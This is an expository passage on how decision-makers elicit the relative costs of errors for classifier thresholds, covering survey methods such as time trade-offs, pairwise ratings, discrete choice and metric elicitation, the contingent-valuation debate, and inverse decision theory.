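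The two methods can give different answers because each relies on a different assumption. The gamble assumes that people weigh a chance of death in proportion to its probability. Someone who hates risking their life will insist on a very high $q$, which makes heart failure look milder than they think it is. The time trade-off assumes that every year of life counts equally. People who care little about the distant future will readily give up years at the end of life, which makes the illness look worse.

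### Jail time against crime

Few people deciding whether to detain a defendant have a survey of this kind to consult. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) set out to provide one using what they call *relative harm valuation*, a method related to the time trade-off. American law allows courts to detain people who haven't been convicted when the public's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but it doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

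Stevenson described the procedure in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast episode. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, say, a month in jail and being burgled. Those who chose jail were asked to choose again with a longer jail term, such as a year. After a few such choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. The survey repeated this for robbery and serious assault.

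The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days, and a serious assault with a month. Stevenson and Mayson report in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* that nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and about a third said they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. The medians in both groups were almost identical to the overall medians.

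The answers go straight into a cost matrix. Here the unit is a month in jail, and detention is assumed to prevent the assault.

| | Would not commit an assault | Would commit a serious assault |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1 |
| Detain for a month | 1 | 1 |

Both entries in the bottom row are 1, because jail is as unpleasant for someone who would have committed a crime as for someone who would not. The formula from the first section gives a threshold of (1 − 0)/(1 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 1. A court should therefore detain someone for a month only if it is certain that the person would otherwise commit a serious assault, and even then detention and release are equally costly. If it detains people for two weeks instead, both entries in the bottom row fall to 0.5, and so does the threshold.

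No prediction tool comes close to that. Stevenson and Mayson cite one widely used tool whose highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month each to prevent one violent offence. Some crimes don't lead to rearrest, but even if the true risk were four times as high, the court would still have to jail ten people for a month each to prevent one offence. The survey didn't cover murder or rape, which could justify detention at a much lower risk.

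Economists more often price such harms by asking people how much they would pay to avoid them, a method called *contingent valuation*. Stevenson and Mayson avoided asking about money because a rich person can offer more than a poor one to escape the same harm. They also asked people to imagine both harms happening to themselves. Stevenson said that if they had asked about a stranger in jail, respondents would have assumed the stranger had done something bad and given less weight to the stranger's suffering.

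Some readers will think such a discount is fair, since the defendant may be to blame for the risk. Stevenson and Mayson reply that the law forbids punishment before conviction, though they admit the intuition is strong. The survey also leaves out the harm that both crime and jail cause to families and neighbourhoods.

Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently devised the same method as Stevenson and Mayson, and used it to judge whether prison sentences are out of proportion to crimes. They asked people how long they would spend in prison to avoid being the victim of various offences. The two teams compare their results in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*. Bambauer and Roth concluded that courts routinely impose sentences more than ten times as bad as the harm from the crime. They also found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to stay out of prison, whereas Stevenson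 and Mayson's results hardly varied by gender.

### Weights from ratings of pairs

A gamble or a time trade-off puts a number on one harm at a time, while the *analytic hierarchy process*, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, covers a whole list of harms. The respondent compares the items two at a time and says how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A doctor might enter these answers in the top right of a grid, and the entries in the bottom left are their reciprocals.

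| | Missed heart attack | False alarm | Six-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed heart attack | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| False alarm | 1/6 | 1 | 2 |
| Six-hour wait | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the three numbers in each row and takes the cube root, which gives 3.63, 0.69 and 0.40. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. (Saaty's own procedure uses the main eigenvector of the grid, which gives the same weights when there are three items.) By these weights, a missed heart attack is 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm, although the doctor said 6.

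The discrepancy arises because the doctor's answers are not fully consistent. If a miss is 6 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm is twice as bad as a long wait, a miss should be 12 times as bad as a wait. The doctor said 8, and couldn't have said 12 because the scale stops at 9. The calculation spreads the inconsistency over all three weights. That is useful when the doctor has made a slip, but here the inconsistency comes partly from the scale's upper limit. The same limit prevents a doctor from reporting that a missed heart attack is as bad as 50 false alarms.

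Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, proposed using the process to set up a model. A policymaker rates the model's usefulness and two measures of fairness against one another. Software turns the ratings into weights, then looks for the decision thresholds, one for younger people and one for older, that give the best weighted total. The researchers hadn't yet tested the method with users, and expected them to struggle with the ratios. The American transplant network has also used the process, in a survey about donor lungs.

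### Choices and the logit formula

In a *discrete choice survey*, respondents pick one of two or more options, then repeat this with different options. The analyst then estimates the costs that best explain all the picks, so respondents never have to give a number themselves.

People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the analyst needs a formula for how often they will pick the worse option. The usual one is the *logit* formula. If option A has value $V_A$ and option B has value $V_B$, the probability of choosing A is

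$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}.$$

The probability is 50% when the two values are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. For the hospital, a program's value could start at zero and fall by $\beta_m$ for each missed heart attack and $\beta_f$ for each false alarm, so the cost ratio is $\beta_m/\beta_f$. Suppose a survey has two questions about programs that each screen 1,000 patients.

| Program A | Program B | Share choosing A |
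|---|---|---|
| 3 misses, 140 false alarms | 5 misses, 80 false alarms | 50% |
| 3 misses, 100 false alarms | 5 misses, 80 false alarms | 73% |

The even split in the top row means that two fewer misses are worth 60 more false alarms, so the cost ratio is 30 and the threshold is 1/31, or about 3.2%. In the bottom row, A has 40 fewer false alarms than in the top row, and the 73% who picked it correspond to a lead of about 1. So $\beta_f$ is about 1/40 = 0.025, and $\beta_m$ is 30 times that, or about 0.75. If people had chosen more erratically and only 60% had picked A in the bottom row, both $\beta$ values would have been smaller, but their ratio would still be 30. A real survey would use many more questions and a computer to find the best fit.

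When a survey compares items without breaking them down into features, the same formula takes a form that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a strength $s$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. These strengths are a poor measure of costs because they reflect how reliably people pick one item as worse, rather than how much worse they think it is. If 90% of respondents say a missed heart attack is worse than a false alarm, the strengths are in the ratio 9 to 1. If everyone agreed, the ratio would be infinite, even if they all thought the difference was small. The survey with numbers of misses and false alarms avoids this problem because its questions make people accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

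People find it easier to choose between two options than to name a cost ratio, but the formula that converts their choices into costs relies on an assumption about why those choices are inconsistent. When answers are pooled, 73% choosing A could mean that every respondent wavers or that 73% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. A simple logit model treats the two cases alike.

### Choosing between whole policies

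Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, asked people about a real advertising budget by having them choose between pairs of options. GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food benefits, spent about $400 a day on Google ads in San Diego, where about 23% of adults in poverty mainly speak Spanish. Spanish speakers submitted only about 7% of the applications that came through the ads, because Spanish-language ads cost more per application.

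The researchers ran trial campaigns to find out what the budget could buy. Under one bidding method, spending everything on English ads brought in 36 applications a day from English speakers and 3 from Spanish speakers. Spending everything on Spanish ads brought in 7 from English speakers and 13 from Spanish speakers. By interpolation, a mix of ads for which 23% of applicants speak Spanish would bring in about 31 applications a day, compared with 39 for English ads alone.

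The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans, of whom 1,532 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each respondent saw all 15 pairings of six possible budget splits, so the researchers could find a respondent's favourite by counting which split won most often, without a logit model. To check whether people were favouring English speakers or efficiency, they showed some groups real trade-offs and others made-up ones in which English speakers cost the same or more to reach.

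With the real trade-offs, 26% to 27% of Democrats and 46% to 48% of Republicans preferred the split that brought in the most applications, after adjustment to match the American population. Most people in both parties would therefore give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers. GetCalFresh later moved its budget to roughly the 23% mark.

The same respondents also answered a simple trade-off question about whether they would rather sign up one Spanish speaker or several English speakers (three in some groups and six in others). Most members of both parties chose the English speakers. An analyst who had asked only this question would have concluded that people want efficiency.

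Koenecke and colleagues argue that the simple question is the wrong one. If each applicant had a fixed value that depended only on language, the best split would always be all English ads or all Spanish ads, but many respondents chose something in between. They seem to care about the overall mix, which no single cost ratio can express. Different trade-offs may also explain part of the gap. In the figures above, going from all English ads to all Spanish ads loses about three English speakers for each Spanish speaker gained (29 for 10), compared with six for one in the simple question.

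The researchers acknowledge that they ran the survey only in English, that they didn't target people who receive food benefits, and that some respondents may have picked the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, show how an algorithm can use preferences about the overall mix. Their example is a program that gives people free rides to court because missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail. They used 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumed that anyone with a ride would turn up. The cheapest way to increase attendance is to give rides to people who live near the courthouse. With an $80,000 budget, that would mean spending $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away.

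Their alternative is to maximise

$$U = \text{average benefit} - \sum_g \lambda_g\,\big|\text{spending per person in group } g - \text{average spending per person}\big| .$$

The benefit can include a value for the ride, a larger one for appearing in court, and extra weight for people who often meet the police and so are more likely to be jailed for missing a court date. The parameter $\lambda_g$ measures how much benefit the policymaker would give up to narrow a spending gap. *Linear programming*, a standard optimisation method, finds the best policy within the budget, and takes a second or two for a problem with 1,000 types of client and ten groups.

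The researchers suggest finding $\lambda$ by showing policymakers a series of possible outcomes and working out which value best fits their choices. They put one such question to 136 Americans whose mix of sexes, ages and ethnicities matched the census. Respondents read about an imaginary place where half of the residents are Black and live farther from the courthouse, and chose how to divide the rides. The vast majority accepted fewer court appearances to give more rides to Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half of the rides on average, but opinions varied widely within each party. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports a similar poll of 144 people, in which only 19% chose the policy that kept the most people out of jail.

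These answers are hard to convert into a $\lambda$. If the penalty applies to the gap in rides, anyone with a $\lambda$ above a certain level will choose exact equality, so a respondent who picks equality reveals only a minimum $\lambda$. Some respondents, more often Democrats, wanted Black clients to get more than half of the rides. This preference doesn't fit the formula, because going past equality both widens the gap and reduces attendance. The method can accommodate these respondents by aiming for a different share, but then researchers have to find out what share each person wants.

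### Metric elicitation

The surveys above use a fixed list of questions. A computer can do better by choosing each question based on the previous answers. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) introduces such a method, called *metric elicitation*, for yes-or-no classifiers. The respondent, perhaps a doctor, sees the results of two classifiers and says which is better.

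The method assumes that the doctor's preferences follow a linear *metric*, a score of the form

$$\text{score} = m_1\,TP + m_0\,TN .$$

Here $TP$ is the share of all patients who are ill and get an alarm, and $TN$ is the share who are healthy and don't get one. A missed case means losing $m_1$ and a false alarm means losing $m_0$, so the cost ratio is $m_1/m_0$. The search for this ratio has four steps.

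1. **Map what is possible.** A model estimates each patient's probability of illness. Each rule for turning probabilities into alarms produces one pair of values for $TP$ and $TN$, which is a point on a graph. The possible points form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. A hospital can reach any point on that line by tossing a weighted coin to decide which of two rules to use for each patient.

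2. **Find the best point for each metric.** Points with the same score lie on a straight line. Raising the score moves the line outwards until it just touches the edge of the region. If the probabilities are spread smoothly, it touches at only one point, which corresponds to raising an alarm at or above a probability of $m_0/(m_0+m_1)$. This is the same threshold as $1/(1+r)$.

3. **Look for a single peak.** Each cost ratio therefore has its own best point on the edge. As the threshold rises from 0, where everyone gets an alarm, to 1, where nobody does, the doctor likes the classifiers more and more until the threshold reaches the best one, and then less and less.

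4. **Narrow the range.** The computer takes five evenly spaced settings, including the two ends of the range, and asks the doctor to compare each with its neighbour. These four comparisons show which half of the range contains the peak (it may be the middle half). The computer discards the rest and starts again with the smaller range.

Every four comparisons halve the range, so the number needed for a precision of $e$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/e)$. If the range of thresholds starts at 0 to 1, getting it below 0.05 takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons, and getting it below 0.001 takes ten rounds, or 40. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate of growth. (Their own version searches over the angle of the line instead of the threshold, but the steps are the same.)

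In tests on simulated respondents with known metrics, the method recovered those metrics almost exactly. In one test, it estimated true weights of 0.98 and 0.17 as 0.99 and 0.17. Real people make mistakes, and the guarantees cover these only when the respondent considers the two classifiers nearly equally good. The resulting error remains however many questions the computer asks. A wrong answer to an easier comparison can be worse, because the computer may permanently discard the half of the range that contains the correct value.

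Ali and colleagues carried out the first study with real people. Their ten subjects were 25 to 28 years old, and five said they knew nothing about machine learning. They compared pairs of cancer classifiers on a web page that showed the results for 100 patients in flow charts and bar charts. The classifiers came from a model trained on a public set of 699 breast tumour samples. The computer stopped when the range was narrower than 0.05.

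| Threshold found | Cost ratio | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 31 | 2 |
| 12.5% | 7 | 3 |
| 14.1% | 6.1 | 3 |
| 32.8% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 35.9% | 1.8 | 1 |

All ten subjects thought that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, by ratios ranging from about 2 to 31. Each subject then made 15 more comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The metric predicted at least 87% of these choices for nine subjects and 73% for the other. However, some random pairs are easy, and any metric that puts more weight on missed cancers than on false alarms would predict those choices correctly. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no simpler method to compare with theirs.

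A precision of 0.05 also leaves a wide range of possible ratios when the threshold is low. The final range was about 3 percentage points wide, so the thresholds of the two subjects at 3.1% could have been anywhere from 1.6% to 4.7%, giving ratios from 63 down to 20. For the subject at 35.9%, the same width leaves the ratio between 1.7 and 1.9. A hospital choosing between heart-attack thresholds of 1% and 2% would need several more rounds.

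In interviews afterwards, the subjects agreed that comparing classifiers was easier than naming a ratio. They also wanted to see what share of the cancers each classifier caught, and to read a description of how each kind of mistake affects a patient emotionally and financially. Without that description, respondents have to imagine the consequences, so two people may give different answers because they imagine different ones.

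*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extended the theory to classifiers with more than two categories, to metrics that penalise unequal treatment of groups, and to metrics with squared terms. Squared terms allow the hundredth false alarm to count as worse than the first, which a linear metric does not.

*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds attributes that don't appear in a table of errors, such as the price of running a model or the time it takes to answer. Its algorithm runs a separate search for each attribute, comparing it with accuracy on one category. In the researchers' tests, a classifier with two categories and two extra attributes took 120 comparisons, and one with three categories and three extra attributes took 200. The respondents were simulated, and few doctors would sit through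 200 comparisons. The method also requires knowing how much accuracy a hospital must give up for a faster or cheaper model, which the researchers assumed. It can't handle an attribute that is good only up to a point, such as the length of a chatbot's answer.

Another option is to let people search for a threshold themselves. Hsiao, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, built an interactive tool in which participants set risk thresholds and see how each setting trades one measure of fairness against another. An analyst could convert each threshold into a cost ratio, but participants who are watching fairness measures may choose a threshold for reasons unrelated to the cost of either mistake. Hsiao and colleagues are using the tool to study which settings people consider fair and whether the tool's design changes their minds.

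## How far stated costs can be trusted

A doctor who says that one missed heart attack is as bad as 20 false alarms may have believed this for years, or may have made the number up on the spot. The methods in the last section would produce the same threshold in either case. Economists have argued for more than thirty years about whether such answers measure anything, mostly in connection with oil spills.

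### The price of an oil spill

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off the coast of Alaska. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) describes a survey that Carson and his colleagues carried out for the state. They estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another study put the loss to visitors at only $4 million, so almost all of the $3 billion was *passive-use value*, the value people place on protecting somewhere they may never visit. Exxon settled for roughly $3 billion, then held a conference to present research it had paid for, which concluded that contingent valuation, the method used in the survey, was unreliable.

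The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing oil damage, so it asked six experts whether contingent valuation surveys could be trusted. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, gave a qualified yes. They said a careful survey could be "the starting point" for a court, but its designers had to prove that it was reliable. The panel would reject a survey if, for example, many people refused to answer or the stated values hardly changed with the size of the damage. It also wanted researchers to test their surveys against the results of real referendums.

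Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, wanted a stricter test: the values people put on the parts of a package should add up to the value they put on the whole. They knew of no survey that had passed. They blamed this on "an absence of preferences", and if they were right, better questions wouldn't help. Carson gives more weight to whether survey answers agree with behaviour, such as how far people travel to a lake or how they vote.

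### Answers with nothing at stake

People can be generous in a survey if they will never have to pay. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay *hypothetical bias*. Arrow and colleagues describe a test involving two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. Researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep the rivers flowing, and gave a similar group the chance to donate. More people promised money than gave it, but those who gave donated about as much each as the others had promised.

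People usually say they would pay more than they actually do, but estimates of the gap vary. Carson reports that *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35, with a few ratios far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 results from 87 studies, concludes that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

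Carson replies that many of these experiments tell people their answers will have no effect, which a good survey would never do. Appeals for donations have a different flaw, because a respondent can say yes, which may get the appeal started, and then leave others to pay. He prefers a yes-or-no question about a compulsory payment, such as a $30 tax to fund a clean-up, in a survey that the government will take into account. Respondents then do best to answer truthfully, because the tax makes them better off only if the clean-up is worth more than $30 to them.

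Carson also cites 616 comparisons from 83 studies, in which survey values averaged 0.89 times the values inferred from behaviour. This is good evidence about things people visit or live near, but weaker evidence about passive use, such as caring about a distant coast, which leaves no travel costs to compare. He also notes that published studies tend to find either close agreement or a very large gap, so either side can pick results that suit it. The few American surveys worded like real ballot questions are more helpful, because some of those ballots involved passive use. These surveys predicted the votes well, and somewhat understated support when researchers counted "don't know" as "no".

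Hypothetical bias may matter less for a decision threshold than for a court award. The threshold depends only on the ratio of two costs, so overstating both by the same factor doesn't change it. Arrow and colleagues say that market researchers have found surveys better at measuring relative demand than absolute demand.

But the bias doesn't always cancel out. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who had people make ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. When the prizes were real, people chose the safer gamble in about five of the ten choices at low stakes and about seven when the prizes were 90 times as large. When the prizes were imaginary, they chose it in about five even at the higher stakes.

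Suppose respondents in the standard gamble likewise accept twice the risk of an imaginary death that they would accept of a real one. In the last section's example, the stated costs were 0.1 for heart failure and 0.001 for a false alarm, so the true costs would be 0.05 and 0.0005. The cost of death stays at 1 by definition. A miss then costs 0.02 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 60 times as much as a false alarm, and the right threshold is 1.6% instead of 2.4%.

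*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned test closer to algorithmic fairness. In it, 1,000 crowdworkers would transcribe handwriting and then vote on how to share out bonuses. The votes would determine real bonuses for half of the workers and be hypothetical for the rest. Half of each group would also see how each scheme would affect the range of payments. The researchers would then check whether hypothetical votes could predict real ones. The paper sets out only the design, so it doesn't show how much the two kinds of vote differ. Results from other fields are fairly encouraging. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) cites several studies in which carefully designed questions predicted real choices or gave estimates similar to those based on real choices.

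### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the best-known experiment from the oil-spill dispute, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Critics explain this *scope insensitivity* by saying that people put a price on the "warm glow" of doing something good, which is much the same however many birds they save.

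The same habit would make an estimate of error costs unreliable, because the result would depend on which number the researcher happened to put in the question. If a respondent would accept 60 extra false alarms to prevent 2 missed heart attacks, the cost ratio is 30 and the threshold is 3.2%. If the same person would still accept only 60 to prevent 20, the ratio falls to 3 and the threshold rises to 25%.

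Defenders of contingent valuation found a flaw in the bird study. The shoppers also read that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were "about 2%". Anyone who cared about the survival of the species rather than individual birds could reasonably see little difference between the two losses. Michael Hanemann later repeated the study in a shopping mall, with losses of 1% and 10% of the population, and people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss. Carson found 30 other tests in which the stated value changed with the size of the good. In two large ones, about DDT off the coast of Los Angeles and a conservation area in Australia, people valued the larger good almost twice as highly as the smaller one.

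These results show that survey answers can be sensitive to scale, but not that stated values rise in proportion to the harm. A cost matrix requires proportional values because it treats ten missed heart attacks as ten times as bad as one.

Diamond and Hausman's adding-up test comes closer to what a cost matrix requires. Suppose one group would pay $50 to clean two lakes, and a second would pay $30 to clean the first lake alone. A third group, asked to imagine that they have already paid for the first lake and it is now clean, should offer $20 for the second. Carson objects that this asks people to imagine a lot, and that they fail the test even with ordinary goods. In one experiment, students failed it with coffee and pizza.

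Students presumably have preferences about pizza even though they fail the test, so failing it doesn't prove that preferences are absent. But if people's values for several harms don't add up, a hospital that sums costs over thousands of patients will get the wrong total, whatever the reason. The hospital should at least ask people about numbers of errors similar to those its software will make.

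### Wording and anchors

People can make opposite choices when the same result is described in two ways. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first response. When a different group read that 400 people would die under the first response, only 22% chose it. A hospital could get the same kind of reversal by telling one group of patients that its software catches 97.5% of heart attacks and another that it misses 2.5%.

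Arrow and colleagues accept that wording affects the answers in every survey of attitudes. They reply that it also affects real referendums, whose results people still treat as evidence of what voters want. This is a fair defence of using surveys in public decisions, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two wordings. The hospital can test both, and should report a range if they give different thresholds.

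A related problem arises when researchers ask people what they would pay to avoid a loss and what they would accept as compensation for it. People usually demand much more than they would pay. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, counts this gap as a lasting failure of the method. Carson replies that economic theory predicts a large gap for public goods, and that gaps of similar size appear in real markets. In the hospital's case, the number of false alarms people would want eliminated in return for missing one more heart attack may well be larger than the number of extra false alarms they would accept to catch one more.

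An irrelevant number can also influence an answer, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played students an unpleasant noise, then asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for various lengths of time, knowing that they might really have to listen. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer noises.

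This result supports the view that people often construct a preference during questioning, using whatever cues are available, rather than recalling one they already have. Hausman makes the same claim about contingent valuation, describing respondents as "inventing their answers on the fly". The result also shows a weakness in tests of scale, because the students would have passed one even though an arbitrary number had shifted all their prices. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis and colleagues repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

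The NOAA panel suggested using a few standard oil spills as anchors. Experts would agree on the damage from each, and survey respondents would say whether a new spill was better or worse than each one. A hospital could do the same with a reference mistake, such as an unnecessary night under observation. Respondents would only have to make comparisons, but the resulting estimates would depend on the value the experts had given the reference mistake.

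The panel's favoured yes-or-no format spares people from having to name a price, but each answer shows only whether the respondent's value is above or below the price in the question. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, examined 120 data sets from surveys of this kind. In 22% of the comparisons between two prices, support was greater at the higher price. Small samples may explain much of this, since the surveys averaged only 71 people per price. The method of analysis also mattered a great deal. A method designed to give a lower bound produced an average value of 332, another gave 533, and two others gave more than 1,000. (The figures mix currencies, so only the difference between methods means anything.)

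Hausman concludes that contingent valuation should have "zero weight" in public decisions until someone solves its problems. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013) replies that this goes too far, but accepts that the debate isn't over. Both camps have interests in the dispute, since Carson, who defends the method, worked on the government's case against Exxon, and Hausman edited the volume of research that Exxon funded.

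A court that ignores a survey can refuse to award damages for passive use, but a hospital that ignores its survey still has to set a threshold, and will then rely on somebody's unexamined judgement. A survey with known faults may still improve on that judgement. It would be hard to use such a survey to defend a threshold of exactly 2.4%, but much easier to use it to defend choosing 2% over 41.8%.

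### Described risks and experienced risks

Surveys describe risks in words and numbers, whereas a working doctor learns about them case by case. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared these two ways of learning about risk in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to discover the odds by pressing two buttons as often as they liked before choosing.

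People seem to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience, partly because they may, by chance, never see the rare event. In one experiment, students learned the odds by pressing buttons, typically about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time. Later studies found that the difference between reading and experience shrinks, but doesn't always disappear, when people see samples that match the true odds.

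An emergency doctor sees false alarms on every shift but may never learn that a patient died after being sent home. After reading a description of a missed heart attack, the doctor might state a high cost ratio of misses to false alarms, but act on a much lower one at work. The description corrects for the cases the doctor never hears about, but it may also lead the doctor to give a rare death too much weight.

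### The same kidney, ten times

If people have settled views about moral questions, they should give the same answers on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and there were up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, six pairs came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. This was one of the harder pairs:

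| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

People gave Patient A the kidney 52.9% of the time. On average, they departed from their own usual choice 13.6% of the time for this pair, and between 12% and 14% of the time for all three hard pairs. For the three easy pairs, the average was 1% or less. Only five of the 52 people chose consistently for all six pairs.

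Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Because the models are imperfect, agreement was only 88.6% even for an imaginary respondent who always followed the same rules. The small gap between same-person and different-person agreement is probably an underestimate, since the models of different people used all of each person's answers, while the models of the same person used only one session's.

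Haste doesn't seem to explain why answers were unstable, since those that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than the rest. People wavered most when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims, and someone who is indifferent can choose either patient without being inconsistent.

Even harmless wavering is a problem for metric elicitation, which narrows down a cost ratio by asking about closer and closer cases. Suppose that each of five rounds depends on one close comparison, and that a doctor departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. The chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. Many of these departures would hardly change the result, but an early one could make the final ratio badly wrong.

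*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger study. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. Others, including most of the 153 in the least stable group, kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

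Keswani and colleagues then trained software to predict each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Predictions for the least stable group also got worse over time in three of four tests. Respondents in both studies were members of the public with no stake in the decision, so doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. The studies also lasted only days or weeks, which left little time for people's values to change.

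### Which remedies work

Real stakes reduce overstatement but don't remove every bias. The students in the noise experiment were still biased, even though they knew they might really have to listen. Hospitals also can't attach real stakes to most of the harms they care about. The nearest substitute is to tell respondents truthfully that the hospital will use their answers to set its threshold. The match between survey answers and real ballots is good evidence that this can work for taxes and public goods, but nobody has shown the same for the cost of medical errors.

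Researchers can also warn people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate, or count a "yes" only if the person is sure of it. Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence that such corrections reduce hypothetical bias. They can lower the average answer, but without a real payment to compare it with, nobody knows how much lower it should be.

Consistency checks catch people who aren't paying attention. Both kidney studies included them, and Boerstler and colleagues used pairs of patients in which one would lose years of life from the transplant. Otherwise, the checks may only make answers look better. Arrow and colleagues warned against asking the same person about several sizes of oil spill, because respondents would guess what the researcher wanted and raise their answers to match. It is safer to ask separate groups, as the bird study did.

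Repeating a question reduces random error. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. Repetition doesn't help when someone is indifferent, but it reveals the indifference, which a single answer would hide. For a threshold based on many people's answers, a larger sample also averages out random wavering. Neither method removes a bias that affects every answer, such as one caused by the question's wording.

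Information and deliberation are harder to judge because they are supposed to change people's answers. *Information, consequentiality and credibility in stated preference surveys*, a study of climate adaptation, notes that many surveys have found such changes but that the reasons are less clear. When asked to give their reasons, two people interviewed about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should matter. A hospital would have good reason to prefer answers that people have thought through, but records of choices alone can't show which answers those are. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who come to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they care about, or may just be tired.

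## Inferring error costs from experts' decisions

A hospital that doubts its survey answers can use inverse decision theory to infer error costs from the decisions its doctors already make. The method was first used to study doctors who chose treatments based on a few yes-or-no tests. Laidlaw and Russell later worked out how many decisions an analyst must observe to infer the costs, and when no number is enough.

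### Finding the point where decisions switch

To find an expert's threshold $c$, the analyst needs to know each past patient's probability of a heart attack, given what the doctor knew, and whether the doctor treated the patient. Suppose the doctor sent home everyone with a probability of 9.6% or lower and treated everyone with a probability of 10.3% or higher. Then $c$ is between those two figures, at about 0.1, which again gives a cost ratio of about 9.

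Only patients close to the switch narrow the range. If the doctor treats someone whose risk is 70%, the analyst learns that $c$ is at most 70%, which was never in doubt. To get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true $c$, the analyst needs at least one patient just below it and one just above it, each no more than $\epsilon$ away. Laidlaw and Russell write $p_c$ for the density of patients near the threshold, so each of these two narrow bands contains a share of about $p_c\,\epsilon$ of all patients. The chance that $m$ patients all miss one particular band is at most $e^{-p_c\epsilon m}$. Doubling this to cover both bands, and requiring the result to be no more than a small probability $\delta$, gives

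$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}.$$
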